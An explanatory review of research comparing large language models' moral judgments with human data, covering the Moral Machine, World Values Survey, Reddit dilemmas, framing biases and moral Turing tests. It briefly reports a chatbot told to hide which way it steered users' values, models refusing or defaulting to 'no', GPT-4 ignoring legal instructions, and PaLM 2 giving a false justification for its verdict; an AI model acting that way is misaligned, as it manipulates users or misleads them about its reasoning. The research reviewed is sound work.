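# How the moral judgments and preferences of large language models compare with those of human populations

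## What is compared, and how

Large language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Companies then train them further to act as assistants. They readily answer moral questions, and since about 2020 a growing number of researchers have compared the models' answers with people's answers to the same questions.

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) asked visitors to a website what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. In one scene, the car will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing against the signal if it stays on course. If it swerves, it will kill its own three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. A great many other scenes followed the same plan. Five years later, *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) put dilemmas of the same design to GPT-3.5, GPT-4,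 PaLM 2 and Llama 2, all leading models of the time. People answer by clicking on a picture and models answer in text, but both choose a group to spare, so researchers can count their choices.

The most practical reason to study models' moral judgments is that people now take advice from models. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with Claude and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In roughly 6% of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Ethics was one of nine topics, and three-quarters of the requests concerned health, careers, relationships or money, though a question about whether to leave a partner is often a moral question too. Claude's users are not a cross-section of the public, but a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026 found that one in ten used chatbots for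 emotional support. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes long conversations in which some people repeatedly asked a model whether they were doing the right thing, then adopted its verdicts as their own standards. The advice may also have lasting effects. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports such effects from a chatbot that had instructions never to tell users which way it was steering them.

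Researchers also use models as stand-ins for human subjects, since surveys are slow and expensive, but the stand-ins are useful only if they answer as real people would. In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) had a model write descriptions of 93,312 fictional people, one for every combination of attitudes on ten cultural variables, and then had a model answer questionnaires as those people.

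People also disagree about whether AI systems will share human values as they come to act with less supervision. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of models, and estimated that the number of such papers doubles about every 14 months. Both sides can find a result to cite, but what a result supports depends on which people the researchers compared the model with, what they asked it, and how they scored the answers.

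### How a model comes to give a moral answer

Models are trained in stages, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) covers in textbook form. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers to get better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. The text includes sermons, court judgments, advice columns and arguments between strangers. To predict this text well, the model has to learn how people talk about right and wrong, including that they disagree. After pretraining, it can continue a pious tract or a cynical one equally fluently.

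Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers supply examples of good answers, and people or other models grade the answers the program produces. Training on these examples and grades makes the approved kinds of answers more likely. The assistant's moral judgments therefore depend on both what people have written and what developers reward. If a study compares only the finished assistant with the public, researchers cannot tell which of these produced a match.

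A model's answers also depend on chance. The model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and software then draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Suppose a model gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.7 and "unacceptable" 0.3. At temperature 1, it will answer "acceptable" about 70 times in 100. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely option, so every answer will be "acceptable" and the data will not reflect the 0.3 probability of "unacceptable". In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked models about each dilemma as many times as they had human judgments of it, and tried both settings. Every model they tested came closer to the split in human judgments at temperature 1.

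Repeated draws from one model can produce the same split of answers as a group of people, but for a different reason. When 100 people split 70 to 30, most of them presumably hold a view that they would repeat tomorrow, whereas a model's 70 to 30 split comes from a single system giving different answers to the same question.

Many current models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out a chain of thought before they answer. The answer then depends partly on that text, so one model can produce two sets of verdicts, and researchers have to state which they collected. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) includes models with the mode on and with it off. The models judged 10,000 driving dilemmas without reasoning but only the first 5,000 with it, because reasoning takes longer.

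### The human yardsticks

Snoswell and colleagues found that 52 of the 69 papers they reviewed score models against reference answers, which range from crowd workers' labels to experts' judgments. Studies repeatedly use a few large sets of human data.

The largest set of human judgments comes from the Moral Machine, a website that Awad and colleagues launched in June 2016 and eventually offered in ten languages. It collected 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, the visitor chooses which of two groups of one to five characters a self-driving car will spare, and cannot abstain or leave the choice to chance. Each session has 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random, and two focus on each of gender, age, fitness, social status, species (people or pets) and the number of lives. The software also randomly varies whether the car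 must swerve to spare a group, whether passengers are at risk, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

Because many attributes vary at once, the researchers can isolate the effect of one by averaging over the others. They express this effect as a difference in probability. For example, visitors' probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than their probability of sparing old ones. When the choice was directly between young and old, this means they spared the young about three times in four. Visitors also strongly preferred to spare people over animals and more lives over fewer, but only weakly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers.

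The sample is large but not representative, because visitors chose to take part. Only 492,921 of them filled in the survey about their age, income and beliefs. Among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, the number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125, so a pooled world average gives more weight to the countries with the most respondents. Awad and colleagues describe their sample as arguably close to the "Internet-connected, tech-savvy" public that would buy self-driving cars first. The scenarios are also unusually simple, since everyone's age and fate are certain.

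For representative samples, researchers turn to the World Values Survey, whose national teams have asked people about religion, politics and morals since 1981. The seventh wave, dated 2017 to 2022, has 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories, according to the archive record for GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, which combines the wave with a sister survey in Europe. Teams sample the adult population at random and aim for the equivalent of 1,200 interviews in most countries, and more in large and diverse ones. They conduct most interviews face to face and must translate the questionnaire into every language spoken by at least 15% of the population. The American fieldwork took place in April and May 2017, so a study that compares a 2026 model with "Americans" in this wave is using answers given nine years earlier.

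In nineteen of the questions, respondents rate how justifiable acts such as divorce, euthanasia, political violence or cheating on taxes are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) replaced "don't know" and missing answers with zero, then averaged the answers by country and rescaled them to run from −1 to 1. They meant zero to be neutral, but it is below the lowest point on the original scale, so each replaced answer pulls the country's average toward "never justifiable". Such errors in the survey data can be mistaken for disagreement between people and the model.

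According to Moral Foundations Theory in psychology, people everywhere draw on a small set of moral concerns, which cultures develop and weigh differently. The original five were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The theory's first standard questionnaire has 30 items. In some, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is when they decide what is right, such as whether somebody was treated differently from others. In the rest, they rate how much they agree with a statement, for instance that people should not do disgusting things even if nobody suffers.

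In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues review evidence that scores on that questionnaire are not comparable across 27 countries, because people in different places respond to the items in different patterns. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, and describes the populations that psychologists have studied most.) They developed a second version using data from 25 populations, in three studies of 3,360, 3,902 and 1,410 people. It splits fairness into equality (equal shares and treatment) and proportionality (reward according to contribution), and has 36 items, six for each of the six foundations. The respondents were still people "who were educated enough to complete the surveys online", in the researchers' words, quoted by PsyPost (2024).

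The problem with the first version also applies to models. If Iranians and Americans can get the same score on a questionnaire for different reasons, a model that matches the American score may do so for yet another reason. Psychologists have tested whether the items are related to one another in the same way in different human populations. Researchers who give the items to a model need the same kind of evidence before they interpret its score as they would a person's.

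Short vignettes offer a more concrete test of the same theory. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* explains that each vignette describes a violation of one moral foundation, with sentence structure, complexity and references to social groups controlled. People rate the act from 1 (not at all wrong) to 5 (extremely wrong). The examples in *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* include a boy who skips a queue because his friend works there (fairness) and a morgue employee who eats pizza off a dead body (purity). Even one-sentence vignettes carry local assumptions, so for that study, conducted in Poland, the researchers replaced an American ambassador who mocks Americans in Great Britain with a Polish one in Germany.

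Online advice forums provide messier cases, which resemble what users bring to chatbots far more closely than dilemmas about runaway cars do. On r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum with over 22 million subscribers, people describe a conflict in their lives and strangers vote on whether they were in the wrong. Russo and colleagues collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024, with 684,360 comments. In one post, a 20-year-old supervisor files a disciplinary report on her 16-year-old sister, a cashier in her first days on the job, over a rule the girl did not know.

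However, models are trained on a great deal of Reddit text and may have learned the forum's habits. The team therefore had a model retell each story in neutral language, asked it three times whether the result seemed to come from the forum, and discarded every story for which it said yes at least once. Only 7.2% of the stories remained, leaving 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 judgments, about 32 per dilemma. The filter reduces the risk, but stories that no longer sound like the forum may not be typical of it. The models also judge the retellings, whereas people judged the original posts.

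### Ways of asking

The simplest method is to ask for a rating, as with the vignettes. A rating shows how wrong an act seems, although people and models may use the ends of a scale differently. A forced choice avoids that difficulty by allowing only two answers, but it hides indifference, because someone who barely prefers to swerve gives the same answer as someone who is certain. From many forced choices, researchers can also fit a utility for each outcome, which is a number for how much that outcome counts.

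Open answers allow a model to respond that a case depends on further facts, or that both parties behaved badly, but somebody must then classify the text. Researchers often ask for a verdict and an explanation together, and they asked for justifications in 33 of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed. Russo and colleagues' main prompt tells the model to act as an impartial evaluator, label the behaviour acceptable or unacceptable, and add a concise rationale.

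With any of these requests, a researcher can ask a model for its own verdict or ask it to predict what some group of people would say. A model might call tax evasion wrong and also estimate correctly how many Brazilians would excuse it. A good prediction shows that the model has information about people's values, but is not evidence that it would apply those values itself. A model can also share a population's morals and still predict its answers badly because it lacks information about that population.

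It is not always clear whether a study measures a model's own verdict or its prediction of other people's. Russo and colleagues ran a second set of prompts that told the model to answer as a Reddit user of a given age and gender. The output has the form of a personal verdict but is a prediction of how such a user would judge. Mohammadi and colleagues compared the probabilities that their models, which were small and old, assigned to paired sentences, such as "In the United States abortion is always justifiable" and the same sentence with "never", instead of asking the models to choose. Half of their templates began "People in [country] believe", which plainly concerns opinion. The rest had no such phrase and could pass for a moral claim, a report of local opinion or a description of the law. The team averaged both kinds of template into one score, which therefore does not cleanly measure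 either a verdict or a prediction.

### Correlation, level and spread

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. It doesn't measure whether one set is higher or more spread out than the other, so a study that reports only a correlation doesn't show whether a model's judgments are harsher or more extreme than people's. Suppose people rate three acts 3, 5 and 7 on a ten-point scale of wrongness, and a model rates them 1, 5 and 9. The correlation is a perfect 1 and both average ratings are 5, but the model's ratings are more extreme and differ from the human ones by 1.33 points on average. A model that answered 5, 7 and 9 would also correlate perfectly with people, while judging every act two points more harshly.

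In the car dilemmas, too, a model can match the direction of a human preference but not its strength. If a model's figure for sparing the young is 0.95 and the human figure is 0.49, both favor the young, but the model does so more strongly. Takemoto described the models he tested as broadly in line with people but more uncompromising. Part of such a gap can come from the procedure. The human 0.49 reflects disagreement among many people, whereas a model that leans only slightly toward the young will score close to 1 if it always gives its most likely answer.

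*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) extends this kind of analysis to 52 models. To rank models, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* combines the nine attributes into a single distance, the square root of the sum of the squared gaps between model and people on each attribute. A small distance means the model is close to people on every attribute, but a large one could come from small gaps on all of them or a very large gap on one.

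The spread of answers needs its own measure. Suppose people split 60 to 40 over whether an act is acceptable, and a model sides with the majority every time. Russo and colleagues score this by the difference between the shares that answer "acceptable", which is 0.40 here because the model's answers split 100 to 0. If people had split 95 to 5, the difference would be only 0.05. A model that never varies its answer will thus look worse as human disagreement grows, even if it picks the majority side in every case. A model that chose either answer with equal probability would differ by just 0.10 on the 60–40 dilemma, though it would side with the majority only half the time.

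On a scale with more than two points, a model and a population can have the same average answer even when nobody in the population gives the model's answer. If half of a population answers 1 and half answers 5 on a five-point scale, while a model always answers 3, both average 3. Greco and colleagues use the earth mover's distance, which measures how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. In this example, every answer would have to move two steps, so the distance is 2.

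## Agreement with the average human verdict

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 464 short moral scenarios from earlier psychological studies and compared its ratings with people's. The correlation was 0.95, and it held for people of different ages and genders. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) recount in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* that many readers took this as a sign that models could replace human participants, at least in structured tasks of this kind.

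Matthew Grizzard and colleagues collected ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations from 940 people. They compared the average ratings with the predictions of two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 (of the GPT-3.5 generation) and the later GPT-4o, looking at the size of the ratings as well as their correlation. The correlation was again high, but Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports clear gaps between the models and people in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

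The models also used few distinct scores across the 60 situations, nine for one model and 16 for the other, whereas the human averages took 57 different values. Part of this difference arises because an average over many people can take almost any decimal value. Still, the models gave identical scores to situations that people rated very differently.

Schröder and colleagues' data show that a model's moral ratings can correlate almost perfectly with people's and still differ from them in size. They had Americans and four models rate 30 of Dillion's scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The models were GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of that Llama model trained further on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments. All four correlated with people at 0.97 or above. Yet GPT-4o-mini's average rating was more extreme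 than people's in 29 of the 30 scenarios, and the typical gap was about 0.9 points. People gave −3.0 to a man who stopped his wife from leaving home and −2.2 to someone who copied a classmate's exam answers. GPT-4o-mini gave −4.0 and −3.8, a much smaller difference between the two acts.

The choice of scenarios makes a high correlation easy to get. People's average ratings all lay between 2.4 and 3.4 for the good acts and between −3.5 and −2.0 for the bad acts. A rater who gave every good act one score and every bad act another would correlate with these averages at 0.99. The models' correlations therefore show that they can tell good acts from bad ones, but provide little evidence about whether they rank the bad acts in the same order as people do.

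### When a few words change

All 30 scenarios came from published research, so the models' training data may have included them or similar ones. Schröder and colleagues therefore wrote a second version of each that changed the meaning but kept most of the words. In one scenario, a person cut off a local elder's beard to "shame" him, and they changed a single letter so that the person did it to "shave" him.

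They randomly assigned 374 US raters to the original or the reworded set. The instructions warned that some behaviors might seem bizarre, that surprising words were not errors, and that raters should assume the behavior had happened. The models received the same instructions, along with some rated examples, and answered each query ten times. Four of the pairs show the pattern:

| Change in the scenario | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
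|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.6 → −1.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Closing the elevator door before an elderly neighbor → an elderly mosquito gets in | −2.4 → 1.2 | −3.5 → −3.3 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.8 → 1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |

Across all 30 pairs, people's averages moved by 2.20 points. GPT-4o-mini's moved by 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75, Llama's by 1.18 and Centaur's by 1.25. On the reworded scenarios, the models' correlations with people fell to between 0.46 (GPT-3.5) and 0.64 (Llama).

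Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models respond more to a text's similarity to text they have seen than to its meaning. If so, a high score on a published test may partly reflect recall. A model that has learned how people judge the original scenario will give the same answer to any scenario worded like it, and researchers who test only the original will mistake recall for shared judgment.

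The experiment does not establish memorization, however, since the team did not check what was in the training data. A model might also read "shave" as a typo for "shame" and correct it, despite the instructions. Many of the reworded acts are absurd (one person rescues a tree from an injured kitten), and people disagreed about them much more than about the originals. Ordinary scenarios that no model had seen would be a fairer test of moral judgment. The failure also varied between models, with Llama's ratings moving nearly three times as far as GPT-4o-mini's. All four systems are built on models from 2024 or earlier, so the results do not show whether the leading models of 2026 would make the same mistakes.

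### Choices in the Moral Machine

Each Moral Machine dilemma requires a choice between two groups rather than a rating. Researchers use conjoint analysis to isolate the effect of one attribute, such as age. The method works because the software sets the other features at random, so over thousands of dilemmas they are about equally common among the young and the old, and their effects cancel out.

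Researchers call the resulting difference in probability the average marginal component effect, which runs from −1 to 1. If every dilemma sets young against old and the respondent spares the young in a share *p* of them, the effect is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. An effect of 0.9 therefore means that the respondent spares the young 19 times in 20, and an effect of 0 means that age makes no difference on average.

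Takemoto's study of four models in 2023 used this method, and Ahmad and Takemoto extended it to 52 in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*. Their models date from 2023 and 2024, and include GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Claude 3 and 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and 1.5, and the Llama and Gemma families. Each judged between 5,000 and 50,000 dilemmas in English. (Other languages can yield different preferences.)

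Many of the models shared people's two strongest preferences, for humans over pets and for larger groups over smaller ones. The table gives approximate effects for people and for two OpenAI model families. Where a human figure is a range, the paper gives both values.

| Preference for sparing | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | over 0.9 | 0.9 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.6–0.7 | over 0.9 | 0.7 |
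| Lawful over unlawful pedestrians | 0.3–0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | over 0.5 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Fit over unfit people | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

GPT-4 exaggerates almost all human preferences. For example, people spared the pedestrians about 55% of the time, which is close to indifference, whereas GPT-4 spared them about 75% of the time. *Dropouts in Confidence* (2025) links such exaggeration to overconfidence, because people's decisions reflect their moral uncertainty while models tend to answer decisively.

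Some models had the opposite preferences to humans. Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Haiku favored passengers over pedestrians (−0.4), unfit people over fit ones (about −0.5) and people of lower social status over those of higher status (−0.3). Two small Gemma 2 models preferred to save the smaller group.

Ahmad and Takemoto combined the nine effects into a single measure of each model's distance from people. A model that was off by 0.3 on every attribute would score 0.9. The closest model was the January 2024 version of GPT-4, at 0.6. Among open models, whose sizes are public, larger ones tended to be closer, with a rank correlation of −0.54 between size and distance. The Llama models with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) scored 0.7 to 0.8, while most of the small models scored above 1. But the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 was further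 from people than the 1-billion-parameter version.

Updates did not reliably bring models closer to people's judgments. GPT-4o, at a distance of 0.9 to 1.0, was further from people than GPT-4 had been, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama moved from 0.8 to 1.6 between versions 3 and 3.1. Claude Sonnet moved closer, from 1.2 to 0.9, between versions 3 and 3.5. Gemini 1.5 Flash went from strongly favoring passengers (−0.7) to equally strongly favoring pedestrians (0.7) between two releases with the same name, so a finding about "Gemini" can be out of date within months.

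A shorter distance also may not always be better. People's mild preferences for saving athletes over obese people and executives over people of lower status count toward the human average, so a model without them gets a worse score. Ahmad and Takemoto note that Germany's ethics code for automated driving calls for equal treatment regardless of demographic features. A manufacturer following that code would want a car without these preferences.

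In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers to such dilemmas changed when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" were replaced with "(A)" and "(B)", and that biases in how the options were presented had confounded earlier results. They conclude that earlier claims about models' moral judgments cannot be upheld. The effect of such a bias depends on the study's design. If the order of the options is random, a tendency to choose the first one pulls every measured effect toward zero, so the model looks more indifferent than it is. If the first option is always the one in which the car stays on course, the same tendency looks like a moral preference for not intervening. Such a bias would not by itself produce GPT-4's strong preference for saving more lives, but it could easily distort the weaker effects.

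Refusals also complicate the comparison. In Takemoto's study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made a clear choice in about 95% of dilemmas and the smallest Llama 2 model in about 80%, and Takemoto excluded the rest. A larger Llama 2 model almost never chose, so it is missing from the results. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, which put existing dilemmas to ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet, responded to refusals with a standard follow-up asking the model to pick an option. The two procedures measure slightly different things, since a model that picks an option only under pressure may have no settled view.

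### Action, inaction and the word "no"

The wording of a question can change a model's verdict even when the labels and order stay the same. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tested this with GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In the first of four studies, they gave 22 dilemmas to the models and to 285 people from a representative US sample. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, describes 13 of these as moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide or report wrongdoing. The other nine set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save household water in a drought. The models answered more altruistically than people did in the group problems. In the moral dilemmas, they favored inaction more often than people did, even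 when acting might have helped more people.

Preferring inaction in this way is called omission bias, and people have it too. They tend to find harm they cause by acting worse than equal harm they allow. To measure this bias, researchers keep the outcomes fixed and change which choice counts as acting. Suppose someone hates a job that helps many people. If they already have the job, the altruistic choice is to do nothing and stay. If they have only been offered the job, the altruistic choice is to act and take it. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time in either case. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing.

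The models were also biased toward answering "no". For example, if your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call, a model may answer no when asked whether you should leave the call to help. It may also answer no when asked whether you should stay on the call instead of helping, which contradicts its first answer. Omission bias cannot explain both answers, because a model that preferred inaction would say yes to staying. In dilemmas based on the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, switching between such wordings changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

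A bias of this size can create or hide agreement with people. Suppose a model's answers favor helping 45% of the time when "yes" means help, and 75% of the time when "no" means help. If about 45% of people favor helping under either wording, a study that uses only the first wording will find a match, and one that uses only the second will find a gap of about 30 points. Asking both ways and averaging gives a better estimate, although the average of two contradictory answers may not describe any preference the model has.

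Cheung and colleagues traced the biases to post-training. They compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained text predictor, the assistant that Meta made from it, and Centaur. The assistant showed both biases strongly, while the text predictor and Centaur did not. Maier told Dolan that the biases arose from attempts to train in what a company and its users considered good chatbot behavior. Plausibly, graders reward caution, which often takes the form of "no" or "don't". The comparison covers only one family of models, so it is an inference that the biases of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 have the same origin. Centaur lacks these biases but is still not a good substitute for people, as its ratings of Schröder's reworded scenarios show.

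### Trolley problems and the law

In the best-known trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. A utilitarian would pull the lever because fewer people would die, but a deontologist, who holds that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences, might refuse to sacrifice one person to save five. In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini on 41 such dilemmas to learn what would happen if judges took advice from models.

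The researchers put each dilemma to o3-mini 25 times, and to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between 25 and 100 times at each of three temperature settings, for a total of 20,498 answers. They compared these with human answers from earlier experiments and from a popular trolley game on the website neal.fun. People chose to intervene, sacrificing some to save others, 52% of the time on average, and the models did so 64% of the time.

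The averages understate the disagreement, because the models and people also differed about which dilemmas justified intervening. Their rates of intervention were close in very few of the 41 dilemmas. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, gave 60% of the models' answers and often declined to decide, which Engel and colleagues counted as choosing not to intervene. GPT-4 and o3-mini intervened more often. The human answers came from visitors to a website of comic trolley problems, who are not a representative sample of the public and may not have taken every choice seriously.

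Judges are not supposed to match public opinion. Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a provision that let the government shoot down a hijacked plane to save people on the ground, because human dignity forbids weighing lives against each other. A legal assistant in Germany would have to apply that principle even if most Germans disagreed with it. Engel and colleagues therefore added instructions to their prompts telling the models to treat dignity as absolute, to save as many lives as possible, or to balance the two. GPT-4 essentially ignored the instruction to treat dignity as absolute and kept giving utilitarian answers. The newer o3-mini followed that instruction but did not balance dignity against the number of lives when told to. GPT-3.5 was easier to steer but often refused to answer.

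The journal version of the study adds four models from other companies. According to its abstract, reproduced in Roth's *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the human respondents. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite responded most to the instructions, while Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo had a strong utilitarian bias and responded little. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model, is the newest in any of these comparisons. The abstract gives no figure for the remaining gap between Claude and the respondents, which could still be large.

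Engel's models intervened more than people did, while Cheung's favored inaction more than people did. Several differences between the studies could account for this. Engel and colleagues asked for a choice between intervening and not intervening, mostly in trolley-like cases where the numbers of lives are clear. Cheung and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about realistic dilemmas. The two studies also used different models and human samples. How long a model reasons before answering can also affect its verdicts in trolley cases. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) used a third set of dilemmas and found that two models of the GPT-3.5 family were no more utilitarian than people. The claim that models are more utilitarian than people is therefore too general to be useful, because whether it holds depends on the model, the type of dilemma and the form of the question.

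### Judging reasons without knowing the author

Garcia and colleagues mainly wanted to know what people think of a model's justifications. Their study belongs to a line of work that began with the moral Turing test, which Allen and colleagues proposed in 2000. In Alan Turing's original test, a computer passes if human judges cannot tell its conversation from a person's. The moral version applies the same standard to conversation about right and wrong. Because a computer could fail by sounding *better* than a person, Allen and colleagues also proposed a comparative version, in which judges say which of two responses is more moral.

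In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran both versions with GPT-4. Their 286 US participants read ten pairs of short passages, each explaining why an act was or was not wrong. In each pair, a student had written one passage and GPT-4 the other. In one pair, the student and GPT-4 both condemned a man who holds a passerby at gunpoint to get money for drugs. The student stressed that the man had hurt an innocent, hard-working person, and GPT-4 cited the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy.

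Participants first compared the passages without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They rated GPT-4's reasoning as better on almost every dimension, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked participants to identify it. They did so more often than expected by chance. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized GPT-4's answers by their quality.

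The student passages were a modest standard for comparison, since they came from 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course who had been asked for only a few sentences. The researchers picked the best answers and limited GPT-4 to 600 characters to reduce the effect of length, but its passages still averaged 405 characters against the students' 324. Dillion and colleagues later used a stronger comparison, an expert ethicist. Schröder and colleagues report that participants in that study rated GPT-4o's moral reasoning as slightly more moral, trustworthy and correct than the ethicist's.

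Garcia and colleagues asked 30 people, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 for yes-or-no judgments, with justifications, on 60 moral and non-moral scenarios. New participants then guessed whether a person or a model had written each response, with a small payment per correct guess, and said whether they agreed with it. They identified the source 64% of the time for text-davinci-002 and 71% for text-davinci-003. They agreed more with the human responses in the non-moral scenarios. In "personal" dilemmas, where the agent must harm someone directly, for example by pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley, they agreed more with the models, though this preference was statistically significant only for text-davinci-003.

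Participants agreed less with responses they believed came from a machine, regardless of who had actually written them. Length, typing errors and first-person pronouns influenced their guesses about the source. People may therefore report less agreement with a model's response once they know a model wrote it, even if the wording is the same.

Endorsing a model's reasons is different from reaching the same verdict. In the gunpoint case, both authors gave the same verdict, so participants could only have been comparing the reasons and the prose. Garcia and colleagues' measure averages agreement with the judgment and agreement with the justification, so it doesn't separate the two. In the personal dilemmas, text-davinci-003 was less willing than people to sacrifice someone for the greater good, so participants may have preferred its verdicts as much as its arguments.

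A model can also give an appealing reason that doesn't explain its verdict. In Takemoto's study, Google's PaLM 2 tended slightly to save the smaller group. Takemoto selected dilemmas in which it had done so and prompted it for a reason. The reason it gave was often that fewer people would die. Most people would endorse that reason, but it was false in these dilemmas because saving the smaller group meant that more people would die.

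## Agreement with the spread of human opinion

Distributional agreement requires a model's answers to fall on the options in the same proportions as people's, which is a stricter standard than matching the majority. Suppose 60% of a town's voters say yes to each of ten questions. A model that always answers yes matches every majority but gives the false impression that nobody voted no. To match the distribution, it would have to answer no to each question about 40% of the time. If nearly everyone in the town agreed on a question, nearly all of the model's answers to it would have to be the same.

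A claim that a model matches the spread of human opinion also has to specify the population. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) shows why with an invented example of two equally large groups, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps these two percentages still matches the overall 50–50 split exactly, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

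### Disagreement, indecision and chance

People can split evenly because two camps disagree or because everyone is undecided. Researchers can tell which only by asking the same people more than once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked 82 people to decide which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Six pairs of patients came up as many as 20 times over two weeks, in varying order. For one pair, the answers split 53 to 47, yet people gave their own more frequent answer 86% of the time on average. Random choices would have produced a figure of about 60%. Most of the split therefore came from disagreement between people, and a smaller part from people changing their answers.

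Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people and found that they changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They changed their answers more often when each patient had several advantages over the other. Some people came to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on, while other people's changes looked random. For a model meant to match human judgments, the later answer is the better target if the person has reconsidered, but not if they were merely tired.

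An undecided person may also prefer not to choose. In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues gave 15 choices between two patients who needed a kidney to 62 people who could opt to flip a coin and to 60 people who could not. Those who had the option used it in 275 of their 930 answers, or 30%. Many of the people who chose the coin apparently leaned toward one patient but did not want to decide. If they had no preference, counting each coin flip as half a vote for each patient should predict the votes of people who had to choose. That method gives the less popular patients 23% of the votes, but people who had to choose gave them only 17%. Ignoring the coin flips gives 11%, which is too low. Those who chose the coin may have thought that both patients deserved the kidney, or have been unwilling to "play god".

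Random sampling is a third source of spread in a model's repeated answers. This spread is not evidence of two groups with opposing views, or of anything like a person's reluctance to decide.

### Everyday dilemmas

In a 2026 EACL paper, Russo and colleagues compared the share of people who called the behavior in each Reddit dilemma acceptable with the share of a model's answers that did. The average gap was about 25 percentage points for OpenAI's models, 29 for Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 31 to 34 for the other models. Pooling the answers of all ten models reduced the gap only to 22 points.

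The team also sorted the 1,618 dilemmas into five groups of almost equal size by how strongly people agreed. The models' verdicts were close to people's where at least 90% of the human judges agreed. Where the majority was between 50% and 60%, the gap between models and people rose to about 34 points for OpenAI's models and 30 for the pool. Even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time on these dilemmas.

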